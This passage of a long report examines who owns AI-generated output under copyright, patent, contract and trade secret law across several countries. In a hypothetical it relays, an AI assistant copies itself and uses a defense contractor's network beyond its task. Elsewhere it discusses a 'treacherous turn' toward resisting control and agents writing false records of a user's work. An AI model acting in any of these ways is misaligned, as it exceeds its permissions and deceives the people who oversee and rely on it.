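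The government's lawyers reject the labor-desert argument outright. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused copyright in an alphabetical telephone directory and rejected the theory that "sweat of the brow" earns protection. On this view, making 624 attempts gives no stronger claim than making one. The brief defines the author as the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression, and it cites older disputes between people. A woman who told programmers what a piece of software should do was not an author of the code, and a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan was not an author of the finished drawings. But a man who gave a printing firm a set of maps, with detailed directions for combining them, could be the author of the result, because the printers only carried out his instructions.

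How much a prompter owns then depends on how much the system had to fill in. In one of the government's examples, a user asked Midjourney for a happy white bunny with low ears. It produced four quite different animals, several with their ears up, one with an ear missing and at least one looking unhappy. According to Midjourney's manual, a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake.

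This is good evidence about the software of 2022 but a poor guide to that of 2026. In a footnote, the lawyers exclude newer models that can edit an existing picture from plain-English instructions. They also note that the record contains no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced the 624th. When a model can revise its earlier output, each instruction changes an existing picture, and the user looks more like the man with the maps. If control is the test, then with better tools, people who do less work than Allen did could qualify as authors. But those tools would not help the user in the running example, who specified no part of the advertisement.

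Allen complains of a double standard, because photographers get copyright in pictures that depend heavily on chance. The government answers that randomness does not rule out copyright and is only evidence of how much of the picture came from the machine. It relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde whose photographer had posed him and arranged the costume, draperies and light.

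Allen's case was still undecided when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on November 17, 2026. Allen is asking the court to find that the Office acted arbitrarily. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) notes that such a finding might only require the Office to examine the facts of each application more closely.

According to the same law-firm blog, another claimant may have stronger facts. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program render it in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, because the program had decided how to combine the two images. Sahni sued in May 2026. His photograph is visible in the picture, so it is hard to say what he should disclaim. But he presumably already owns the copyright in the photograph and could sue anyone who copied it. He lacks a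 right in the brushwork, and he did not choose any of the strokes.

### What the Copyright Office cannot see

The Copyright Office handles roughly half a million applications a year and relies mostly on what applicants tell it. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because his picture had become national news. Thaler lost because he insisted on naming his machine as the author. A user who claims authorship of the advertisement and does not mention the agent will probably get a certificate, though a rival who learned the truth could challenge it in court. Honest applicants therefore get weaker rights than dishonest ones, and AI output receives more protection in practice than the rules allow. Samuelson's doubt that officials could tell machine work from human work looks well founded so far.

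The rules on output also interact with the rules on training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training AI models on books was fair use, though they disagreed about whether large numbers of competing AI works could count as harm to authors. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a legal research company that had trained its AI on a competitor's case summaries, but that system did not generate new text. If the California view prevails, the United States will allow training without a license and give raw output almost no protection, a combination that Yang and Zhang's model favors when training data are scarce. No one planned this combination, and the judges in the two lines of cases were answering different questions.

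### China asks for proof

Chinese courts have been more willing to credit the user with authorship. The Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. Li had made a portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu had used it to illustrate a poem without asking. The court found that Li's choice of prompts and settings, and his later adjustments, reflected his own intellectual input. It ordered Liu to apologize and pay him 500 yuan. The court treated the generator as a tool and did not regard the company that designed it as an author, because the designers had made none of the choices behind the picture.

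The judges in *Li* looked for intellectual input, which is close to the desert version of the labor argument, although it depends on choices rather than hours. They also made an incentive argument, that protection would encourage people to create with new tools. The American judges in *Thaler* used incentives to reach the opposite result, but the man in that case claimed to have contributed nothing.

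A court in Changshu awarded higher damages, 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), to a designer named Lin, who had used Midjourney and Photoshop to make a picture of a huge half-heart balloon by the water. A company had posted the picture online, and a real balloon much like it went up at a property development. The damages were for the copying of the picture. The court did not treat the real balloon as an infringement, because copyright does not protect the idea of a floating half-heart. The user's right can therefore be narrow even when the court rules for the user. Under a similar ruling on the agent's advertisement, rivals could still stage the same scene and photograph it.

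Courts have since become stricter. In March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Feng Runjuan's butterfly chairs. Later that year the Beijing Internet Court ruled against a claimant who said he had created an image of a cat pendant with AI. He had kept no record of the original process and offered a later reconstruction instead. The court held that people who claim such images must explain, with evidence, what they had in mind, what they typed, and how they selected and changed the results.

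Requiring records makes more sense than the Zhangjiagang court's requirement that the result be repeatable. But it favors firms that log everything over individuals who don't, and it may be easy to satisfy dishonestly, since an agent that can design a pendant can also write a plausible but false record of its user's work on the design. These are also separate trial court decisions that don't bind other Chinese courts, so Li could lose the same case in another city.

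### Britain and India name an owner

British law is unusual in providing for works with no human author, which the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 calls computer-generated. Under section 9(3), the author of such a work is the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are ...". This gives whoever organized the production the rights to output that American law leaves in the public domain.

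Giving rights to the arranger is based on the incentive argument. Parliament used almost the same words for film producers, who get rights because they raise the money and bring together the people who make the film. Desert has little to do with it, since the arranger need not have done anything creative.

In the running example, it is unclear who made the arrangements. The user set the goal and paid for the run, while the model owner built the system and supplied the computers. The best-known case, *Nova v. Mazooma* in 2006, concerned a coin-operated pool game. The High Court held that the game's designer, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. A model owner could cite that decision, but a player taking a shot chooses among outcomes the designer has already provided for, whereas an AI user decides whether the system produces an advertisement or a novel. A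 court that considered who bore the risk would probably favor the user.

Section 9(3) may apply to no works at all. British copyright also requires a work to be original, which judges now understand to mean the author's own intellectual creation, and something with no human author can hardly pass that test. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government asked whether to keep, clarify or repeal the provision, and leaned toward repeal unless someone could show that it was beneficial. The provision has produced very few court cases in more than 35 years, which is modest evidence that British producers of software and art have not needed it.

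India's Copyright Act has a similar clause, which makes the author "the person who causes the work to be created". This wording points more clearly to the user, who causes a particular work in a way that the model's engineers do not. Sahni also applied in India, where the Copyright Office registered *Suryast* in 2020 with the AI program as a co-author. The following year, the office sent him a notice withdrawing the registration.

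Applied to the advertisement in the running example, the four countries' rules would probably give these results.

| | User types one prompt and keeps the result | User refines prompts, keeps records and edits by hand | Agent makes it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody owns it | User owns the edits and arrangement | Nobody owns it |
| China | Probably nobody | User | Probably nobody |
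| United Kingdom | User, if section 9(3) works at all | User | User or model owner, if section 9(3) works at all |
| India | Probably the user | User | Probably the user |

The countries agree most about output in the middle column, where people do a good deal of the work, but they disagree about output with the least human input, which will become more common.

### Inventions

Thaler also applied for patents around the world on a food container and a flashing light, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention qualifies for one.

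The UK Supreme Court rejected the British applications in December 2023. Thaler had argued that because he owned DABUS, he also owned whatever it invented under the doctrine of accession, which gives a cow's owner the calf. The court replied that the doctrine covers physical things produced by other physical things, and that an invention is not a physical thing. This distinction matters because many people can use an invention at once, unlike a calf, which has to be kept somewhere. Giving an invention to the machine's owner means stopping everyone else from using it.

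In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention, using a test courts had developed for human co-inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a human conceived the invention. Conception is an old legal term for forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in one's mind.

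The user in the running example would struggle to pass the conception test. The user didn't know of the molecule until the agent reported it, and reading the report probably doesn't count as conceiving the molecule. A chemist who picked a target, told the agent which structures to try and worked out why one of them bound would have a much better case. The test therefore favors firms that employ scientists over people who only rent agents. But examiners normally presume that the inventors named on the form are the right ones, so the user might get a patent simply by signing it. The problem would surface years later, when a competitor with a lot to gain had reason to question who conceived the molecule.

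Patent law exists to encourage invention, but its test for inventorship, conception, is a poor measure of both investment and effort. Paying for a drug's trials does not make someone an inventor, however much they spend. If nobody conceived the molecule, it enters the public domain on publication, and any reward for testing it must come from another source, such as the delays on generic copies that Roin proposed.

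### Agents that nobody can trace

Copyright and patent law start with a maker. Older property rules, such as those for wild deer and lost purses, do not need one, and Fagan argues that they can deal with agents that act alone. The newsletter is an orphan of this kind because the record of its owner has been lost.

1. If someone can trace the agent to an originator, accession applies, and the originator owns it.
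2. If the originator is unknown but the software sits on a server that one person or firm alone uses, accession applies again, and the agent goes with the server.
3. If it runs in the cloud, on machines that a company such as Microsoft rents to many customers, first possession applies. The agent belongs to the first party to get decrypted access and take custody of it.
4. If capturing the agent would cost more than it is worth, the government or a charity offers a bounty.

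Fagan justifies each rule on economic grounds. Accession preserves the incentive to build agents and keeps someone accountable for them. First possession quickly gives an ownerless agent to someone who will maintain it and pay its taxes. The captor may work hard to break in, like Locke's man gathering acorns under the oak, but Fagan would reward the work because it is useful, not because it is deserving. The exception for the cloud also helpfully limits concentration, because under accession a few hosting companies would come to own every ownerless agent on their machines.

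Taxes are Fagan's main reason for insisting on an owner. Suppose two automated services prepare simple tax returns for $30 each, at a cost of $20. One has an owner who pays 21 percent tax on the $10 profit and keeps $7.90. The other has no identifiable owner and pays no tax, so it can charge $27.90 and still make $7.90. Customers who see no difference will choose the cheaper one, and in time the taxed services will disappear or become ownerless too. As Cowen put it, an owner could program an AI to do his bidding, "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free".

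Someone in that position is no longer called the owner but keeps most of the advantages of ownership, because he still sets the agenda and enjoys the benefits. Tax authorities could look for whoever directs the agent or receives its money, much as they look for the people behind shell companies, without needing a new theory of property. This would be difficult in practice because anonymous payments could hide the recipient.

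First possession also rewards people for breaking into other people's software, since an agent whose owner has lost the password looks the same as one with no owner. Finders of lost property usually have to report it and wait, and a similar delay would protect careless owners. Dishonest owners are harder to deal with. An owner could hide his connection to an agent, let it earn untaxed for five years, and then "capture" it before any stranger could, using keys he had kept. Making the captor pay the back taxes would stop this, but it would also deter the honest strangers the rule is meant to attract.

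Bounties would not always be worth paying. If an orphaned agent earns $500 a year and costs $10,000 to break into, no private hunter will bother, and the government would collect only $105 a year in tax once somebody owned it. A bounty makes sense for agents that do real damage, or when so many are at large that they are driving taxed competitors out of business.

Fagan also describes how public ownership of a service can replace private ownership. When automation makes the service cheap enough, the government can provide it. The US government already offers free tax filing to people with incomes up to $79,000.

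Accession has the opposite effect on concentration when agents make more agents. Under Fagan's rule, the originator of the first agent would own every agent descended from it, as a farmer owns a herd's offspring. Agents need computing power, but an owner who can pay for it could acquire a great deal without doing anything further. The British ruling on DABUS suggests that an originator might own by accession both the agents and the money they earn, but still have no patent on what the agents discover.

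### Companies run by AI

If owners are hard to find, another possibility is to let the AI-run business hold the property itself. Part of this is technically easy. Fagan cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who observed that banks could let accounts deal with one another using a passcode, with no person's name attached. The law is an obstacle, since Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

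In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. They begin with a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one can tell which agent connected the household to that network.

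An A-corp would act only through a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. Contracts and payments would have no legal effect without the certificate, which would make them traceable to the owner. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to sort agents by their goals. Every agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a manager that shares control with agents with different goals risks losing both. They expect A-corps that choose agents badly to go broke, and those that survive should behave like single actors that fines and damages can influence.

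In the running example, an A-corp would hold the $50,000 and the customers' contracts, and its shareholders would own the A-corp. Like investors in any company, they would own it regardless of how much they or anyone else had contributed to the work. The main argument for this arrangement is accountability, and incentives also support it.

Arbel and colleagues disagree with the D.C. Circuit about whether machines respond to economic incentives. The judges thought they do not, whereas the A-corp depends on agents that do, whether or not they are conscious. Agents that plan, pursue goals and run short of computing power seem likely to respond to losing it. That is a reason to fine them, but a weaker reason to give them copyrights, because an agent whose user has told it to write an advertisement will write it even without the promise of a copyright.

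Some of the objections Arbel and colleagues discuss concern power. One is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. An A-corp would give such a system a lawful way to build up money and computing capacity in the meantime. Another is that AI-run firms could form an oligarchy while people gradually lose influence. The process that is supposed to make A-corps law-abiding also makes this worry more serious, because the firms that survive it are those best at gathering and keeping resources. Human shareholders would hold legal title but might understand little of their company's decisions. They could still collect dividends, and a government could still tax them, as long as the managers kept to the rules.

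Liability is a more ordinary concern. An owner could put one risky agent in each of a hundred thinly funded A-corps and let any that cause harm fail, leaving their victims with nothing to collect. Owners already do this with companies run by people, and lawmakers respond by requiring minimum capital and insurance. Both requirements would be easier to impose if A-corps were compulsory and public. Arbel and colleagues want a registry and doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough.

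Under current American law, an A-corp could hold money, equipment, contracts and trade secrets, but it would have no copyright in anything its AI agents wrote by themselves. A corporation gets copyright in its employees' work only because a human created the work, so an A-corp would have to hire a person to write its advertisements if it wanted copyright in them.

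## Contracts and company practice

Courts have ruled on only a handful of AI outputs, but nearly everyone who uses a commercial AI system has accepted a contract that covers who owns its output. The large model owners all leave ownership of the output to the user. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, the user owns the output "as between you and OpenAI", and OpenAI assigns the user whatever rights it has, "if any". OpenAI's agreement with businesses and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same clause.

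Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also transfers the company's rights in output to users, but only if they comply with the rest of the terms. A user who breaks them could therefore lose a claim to the output as well as the account. Google (2026) transfers no rights but promises not to claim ownership of what users generate. This difference matters only where there is a right to transfer, and American law recognizes no such right in output that no human authored.

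None of these promises makes the output exclusive. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, and its assignment of rights to one user does not cover the output that others receive. If two laboratories get the same molecule from the same model, neither has a contractual right to stop the other from using it.

The contracts define output as what the system returns in response to an input. The $50,000 in the running example is not output because it comes from the user's customers, and no clause in these standard terms gives the model owner a share of it. The user also bears the losses. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what their agents do, including any purchases the agents make. If the user paid $20 a month for an individual account and lost $200,000 because of a faulty ranking program, the standard liability limits would cap any claim at $240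 against OpenAI or $120 against Anthropic.

### Individual and business accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic may train on what individual users type and receive unless those users opt out. This applies to paying subscribers as well as free users. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic trains on conversations that the user has rated or that the company has flagged for safety review.

Businesses get better terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may not train on its customers' content, and OpenAI needs a business customer's explicit consent to do so. Google distinguishes between paid and unpaid services. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), which covered developers building on its models, Google could use prompts and responses from unpaid services to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. For paid services, Google did not use prompts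 or responses to improve its products or have people review them for that purpose. ConductAtlas' summary of a later version, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, describes the same division.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to output | User owns it | User owns it, with the transfer of rights conditional on compliance | Google won't claim it |
| Training on individuals' content | Yes, unless they opt out | Yes, unless they opt out, with exceptions | Yes, for unpaid developer services |
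| Training on business content | Only with consent | Only if the customer opts in | No, for paid developer services |
| What users may not build | Models that compete with OpenAI | Any competing product or service | Machine learning models or related technology |

Services for images, video and sound often keep more rights. When someone shares a video publicly on OpenAI's Sora, OpenAI may use it to promote the service, and other users may remix it there. OpenAI does not assign users ownership of ChatGPT's spoken replies and allows only non-commercial use of them.

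Under the 2025 terms of the image generator Midjourney, a company with revenue above $1 million a year owned the pictures it generated only if it subscribed to one of the two most expensive plans. Every user also gave Midjourney a permanent license to reuse their pictures. Midjourney was in effect selling these companies ownership of pictures that the Copyright Office treats as ownerless, although they were also buying some assurance that Midjourney would not sue them.

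### A contract binds only the people who made it

If nobody holds copyright in the agent's advertisement, the model owner has nothing to assign, which is why its lawyers add "if any". The clause still protects the user, because the model owner cannot later demand payment for the advertisement. But it does not bind a rival that copies the advertisement from the user's website, because the rival never agreed to the contract.

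Unlike copyright, which can be enforced against anyone, a contract binds only those who agree to it. The American case *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) shows that a contract can restrict how material is used even without copyright protection. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a telephone database, which the judges assumed copyright did not cover. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online, although the license in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The appeals court enforced the license against him, but noted that it would not bind someone who found a copy in the street.

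A user could adopt ProCD's method and make customers promise not to reproduce the ranking program. If a customer posted the code online anyway, the user could sue that customer for breach of contract, but not the strangers who downloaded it, because they had made no promise. American courts do not always enforce such promises even against the people who made them. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim that Google had copied song lyrics from the website Genius in breach of its terms of service. The judges thought it was really a copyright claim, and Genius didn't own the copyrights.

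Outsiders cannot use these contracts either. OpenAI and Google both forbid users to pass off AI output as human work. Only Google could enforce its version, because its terms give outsiders no legal rights. A rival could not, for example, enforce it against a user who registered the agent's advertisement as their own writing.

### Charging for access

A model owner doesn't need to own output to make money from it. It can charge for access, as it did in the running example when it took $45,000 of the $50,000. Owning one advertisement does not help the user get the next one, and the price of the next run can change. With 30 days' notice, Anthropic may raise its published rates for businesses or end a contract for any reason. It may also suspend customers if serving them would materially raise its costs.

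Customers' freedom to go elsewhere limits these prices. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reported in July that companies were increasingly sending work to cheaper models and demanding clearer returns. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, responded by proposing that companies judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar". A seller of expensive models would naturally choose that measure, but it also encourages customers to compare sellers.

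Usage-based pricing charges for the work a model does, whether or not the result is worth anything. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test ran up about $2,800 in model charges and earned nothing. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) is therefore too generous in describing developers' spending as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered".

### Forbidding competitors

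The large model owners also restrict what customers may do with the output. OpenAI bans using it to develop competing models, and Google's general terms ban using it to develop any machine learning models. Anthropic's ban covers any "competing product or service", not only models.

Anthropic's clause is hard to apply because a general-purpose model competes with many products. Suppose the user's ranking service does well, and Anthropic later sells drug companies a similar one. Taken literally, the clause could cover the next version of the user's program, which would also put the user's rights in the new code in doubt. A court would probably read the clause more narrowly, and Anthropic would lose customers by enforcing it literally.

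OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older agreement, allowed some exceptions. Customers could use output to train models that sort or classify data, provided they kept those models in-house. They could also use it to adjust OpenAI's own models. A laboratory could train a program to sort its own compounds, but selling that program might have broken the terms.

The best case for these bans is that training is very expensive, and a competitor can avoid much of the cost by training on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The incentive argument supports some protection against distillation. The labor-desert argument is more awkward for model owners, because they trained on other people's writing, often without asking, and they train on individual users' content by default while forbidding those users to train on the model's answers.

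The bans have the same weakness as the user's title. A company that trains on AI-written text from other people's websites may never have agreed to them, and if the text is in the public domain, copyright does not stop the company either. The rule that leaves the user's advertisement unprotected therefore also makes it harder for model owners to stop rivals from training on their models' output.

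A model owner can also choose its customers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide for programs that give only approved participants access to certain models. This could affect concentration more than any clause about output, because a company that can't use the best model gets no output from it to own.

### Taking a share of the results

In the same January post, Friar predicted that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints* quotes an example from the company's podcast in which a customer licenses the technology and discovers a drug that sells well, and OpenAI gets a share of all sales. According to The Information, Friar suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered".

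These remarks led to reports that OpenAI planned to claim part of its users' discoveries. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this in a post on X. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Weil said Friar had been referring to interest from large organizations. He said OpenAI was not making such deals yet, and that any future one would be a custom agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. His account fits OpenAI's current terms, which claim no share of anyone's discoveries, but the post is not a contractual promise.

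OpenAI could receive a share of a drug's sales while the drug company owned the drug. For example, OpenAI might give up $1 million in access fees in return for 2 percent of sales. If a successful drug sells $500 million a year for ten years, the royalty would be $100 million. If only one candidate in ten succeeds, the average royalty per candidate would be $10 million, and the first payment may be a decade away. A model owner with a hundred such agreements can bear that risk far more easily than a small laboratory can. The laboratory might welcome free access for that reason, but more of the eventual income would go to the model owner.

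The royalty also depends on keeping copies off the market. If the molecule has no human inventor and therefore no patent, rivals that never signed with OpenAI may be able to sell it without owing OpenAI anything.

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, expects drug companies to refuse to pay OpenAI royalties. Drugs found with AI generally do better in the first safety trials but are no more likely to win approval, and Albergotti thinks trials, rather than discovery, hold medicine back. Albergotti compares the proposal to offering Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a percentage of his next book. The comparison understates the contribution of an AI system that finds the molecule, since Word does not provide any of a book's content. But a drug company that can rent a similar model for a fee has little reason to give up a share of its sales. OpenAI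 could insist on a share only if its model were much better than the alternatives.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason for sharing results. In a comment that Albergotti quotes, he said scientific discovery with AI may need so much capital that OpenAI might invest in some cases, though it was not doing so yet. If OpenAI paid for the trials, it would have a much better claim under the incentive argument, because few companies will fund trials without a return. That claim would come from its investment, and any other investor could make the same one.

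### Keeping the strongest models in-house

A company that keeps its best model for its own use has no customer to whom it must assign the output. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Because these models have been hard to control in tests, staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a model were kept internal, its owner would be the only user and could keep all of its output that can be kept.

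A company can't keep a mathematical result to itself once it is public. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. An internal Anthropic model disproved this assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. They can own the wording of their paper, but nobody can own the theorem or the agent's lemma.

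Anthropic gave up very little money by publishing the result. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps, even before overhead, so hardly anyone would pay for the method. Publication also advertised the model. By contrast, a discovery that cut the cost of training by 1 percent would save $10 million on a $1 billion run, and the company would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Companies that use their own models internally would therefore tend to put their less profitable discoveries into the public domain.

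A company that keeps its model in-house gives up the fees it could have charged for it. It also lacks the laboratories and sales staff to exploit discoveries in every industry, so it would probably keep the work it can use directly, such as AI research, and find partners for the rest.

### Secrecy in place of copyright and patents

Trade secret law requires no human author or inventor, and it applies to some outsiders who are not bound by a contract. A rival that buys the ranking program knowing it was stolen is liable to the user, even though the two have no contract.

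The ranking program can stay secret for years, but the advertisement is useful only if it is public, and a company will eventually have to disclose what the molecule is to sell it as a drug.

With a rented model, a trade secret passes through another company's computers from the start. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, inputs and outputs are the customer's confidential information, which helps the user show that it took reasonable steps to protect them. A user with an individual account that permits training has a weaker case. In its 2024 developer terms, Google told people not to submit anything confidential to its unpaid services.

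Anthropic may designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review business customers' inputs and outputs for safety, even if it had promised to retain nothing. This doesn't end trade secret protection, because Anthropic still owes the customer confidentiality. But a company that wants nobody else to hold a copy of its molecule's design would have to use another model.

The greater danger is that someone else, such as another laboratory that rents the same agent, could find the molecule and publish it. Trade secret law permits independent discovery, and Anthropic's confidentiality clause makes an exception for it. A secret will probably last longer if the agent worked from data that only one company has, such as years of unpublished test results. Secrecy therefore favors established firms over a user who typed one sentence. It also deprives the public of two benefits of a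 patent, which requires the holder to publish the invention and expires after twenty years.

### Downloadable models

Users can keep their output to themselves by running a model on their own computers. That requires a model whose owner has released its weights, the numbers that training produces. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. By early December, the model ranked first among downloadable models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

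Licenses for downloadable models mostly concern the weights rather than the output. Moonshot's license for an earlier model, Kimi K2, let people use, change and sell it. The only added condition was that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". The license claimed no rights to the output and did not forbid competing models. Meta was stricter in 2023, when it barred people from using Llama 2's output to improve other companies' language models. A year later it allowed this for Llama 3.1, provided that people gave any resulting model they released a name beginning with "Llama".

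A user who downloads and runs the model pays for computing, but the model owner cannot raise the price, withdraw the model or read the output. If the computing in the running example cost $10,000, the user would keep $40,000 instead of $5,000. But the best downloadable models are still some months behind the best rented ones, and a weaker agent might not have found the molecule or the customers.

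The largest downloadable models need expensive machines, so many users pay a host to run them. ConductAtlas quotes the terms of one host, Cerebras, which claims no ownership of the output and leaves ownership to be decided by the terms of the model's developer. Users depend on the host for price and confidentiality, but can usually move to another host that runs the same model.

People who run their own model also give up legal protection. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend many of their paying business customers against claims that the output infringes someone's rights. This promise is quite useful for the advertisement but less so for the molecule, because Anthropic excludes patented inventions contained in an output.

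### Output made by employees

Two contracts usually apply when an employee uses AI at work. The model owner's contract lets the customer keep the output, and the customer is the employer if the employer holds the account. The employment contract normally assigns the employee's work to the employer too. Neither contract can create a copyright in raw output, but the employer seldom needs copyright because it controls the account and the files and can treat their contents as trade secrets.

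Personal accounts cause more problems. If an employee generates an advertisement on one, OpenAI assigns its rights in the advertisement to the employee, and the employer has to rely on the employment contract to claim them. The employer may also lose some secrecy, since OpenAI can train on the conversation by default. If the employee signed up with a work email address, OpenAI or Anthropic may put the account under the employer's control. An administrator can then read its contents, including private projects, and under OpenAI's terms can also lock the employee out.

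As agents do more of the work, employers will get less of their output from their staff and more from the model owner. Employees will then have less to bargain with, even where the law protects their own inventions. In California, an employer cannot claim an invention that an employee developed entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or results from the employee's work for the employer. An employer-paid AI subscription might well count as equipment. It is also unclear whether an invention was developed on the employee's own time if an agent worked on it overnight, following an instruction that the employee typed in ten seconds at the office.

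## Market evidence on prices and production without secure copyright

If people make things because they can own them, they should make fewer once a court rules that they can't. A US district court created a chance to test this in August 2023, when it denied copyright to Stephen Thaler's machine-made picture. *AI Art in the Gig Economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025) examines what followed on online platforms where customers hire freelancers by the job. It is the source for the 32 percent fall in AI art prices that Yang and Zhang cite.

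If the loss of copyright caused the whole drop, a customer who would have paid $100 for a picture nobody else could use paid $68 for one that anyone could copy. About a third of the original price would then have been for the power to exclude others, and the rest for getting a suitable picture made. Many freelancers could still accept the lower price, because generating pictures cost them little. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) reports that DreamUp, an image generator from late 2022, cost less than ten cents a prompt, so fifty attempts cost under $5. Only freelancers whose time on a job was worth nearly $100 would have given up when the price fell to $68.

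Prices can fall whether production rises or falls. Sales would have fallen too if customers wanted AI art less because they could not own it, but would have risen if new sellers were entering the market with better generators. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on the number of jobs and a comparison with similar work that neither the ruling nor the generators affected. By late 2023, such work was hard to find because AI was also competing with hand-drawn art.

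The ruling also upheld the Copyright Office's existing policy, so it changed less than the headlines suggested. Customers who knew the policy had presumably already taken it into account. If so, 32 percent understates what copyright was worth to them.

Other influences could make the figure too high. Five days after the decision, Fiverr (2023), a large freelance marketplace, announced that its chief executive supported the decision and thought the human element gave work its originality. Publicity like that might put customers off AI art whoever owns it. Hwang and Yang (2025) found in *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure* that disclosing AI use harmed creative freelancers but benefited those in non-creative work, a difference that copyright doesn't obviously explain.

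Prices have also fallen without a court ruling. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of freelancers in Bangladesh, a former graphic designer recalls an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, and says people now do it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template websites and AI. Another freelancer's client justified a low offer by saying, without having to prove it, that he could do the job himself with AI.

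The 32 percent figure is therefore decent evidence that AI art keeps much of its price without copyright, but it does little to show how much copyright adds to the price.

### Software companies write it anyway

Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in 2024. Greg Brockman of OpenAI put his company's share at roughly 80 percent. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in April 2025 that AI was generating 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) collects these figures from reports by TechSpot, The Next Web and CNBC. All three figures come from companies that sell AI coding tools and so have a reason to quote high numbers.

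Guadamuz also cites sources outside the big AI companies. A newsletter from DX, which measures programmers' productivity, puts the AI-written share of new code at around half. In a survey by the software company New Relic, two-thirds of technology leaders reported using AI to write or rework a significant amount of code. The share of developers who use an AI assistant at least once a month is much higher, at 92.6 percent, but that doesn't measure how much code AI writes, because a programmer who asks for advice may still write every line.

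The percentages also don't show whether people are writing less code. Suppose Google produced 100 units of code in 2024, of which people wrote 75. If it now produces 300 units, people still write 75 and AI accounts for all the growth. If it still produces 100, people write only 25 and AI has replaced most of their work.

Companies already let AI write their code, even though copyright in that code is not secure. Guadamuz points out that if AI output had no copyright, much of the code in one of the world's most profitable industries would already be in the public domain. He doubts that the law is so simple, and notes that the best-known refusals of copyright for AI output are all American.

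It doesn't follow that software companies could do without exclusion altogether. They have several other ways to keep rivals from taking their business:

- Much of their code stays secret on their own servers.
- A company that releases improvements every week can stay ahead of a copier.
- Customers may stay because moving years of records to another supplier is a nuisance.

Programmers also edit and arrange AI-generated code, so some copyright probably survives in most large programs. And AI has made code so much cheaper to write that output might have grown under almost any copyright rule. Software that companies give customers as readable source code would be a better test, because little besides copyright and contract prevents copying.

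Some producers don't want to exclude anyone, because copies give them free publicity. Guadamuz describes an AI artist called Antrofrog, who posted a popular video of a character solving problems with an umbrella. A few viewers said they would take the character because it had no copyright. Guadamuz suspects that many such characters qualify for copyright, because people first drew them by traditional methods. But he adds that many of these artists care only about attention, and that some give away their characters and tools.

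### More books, less money for each

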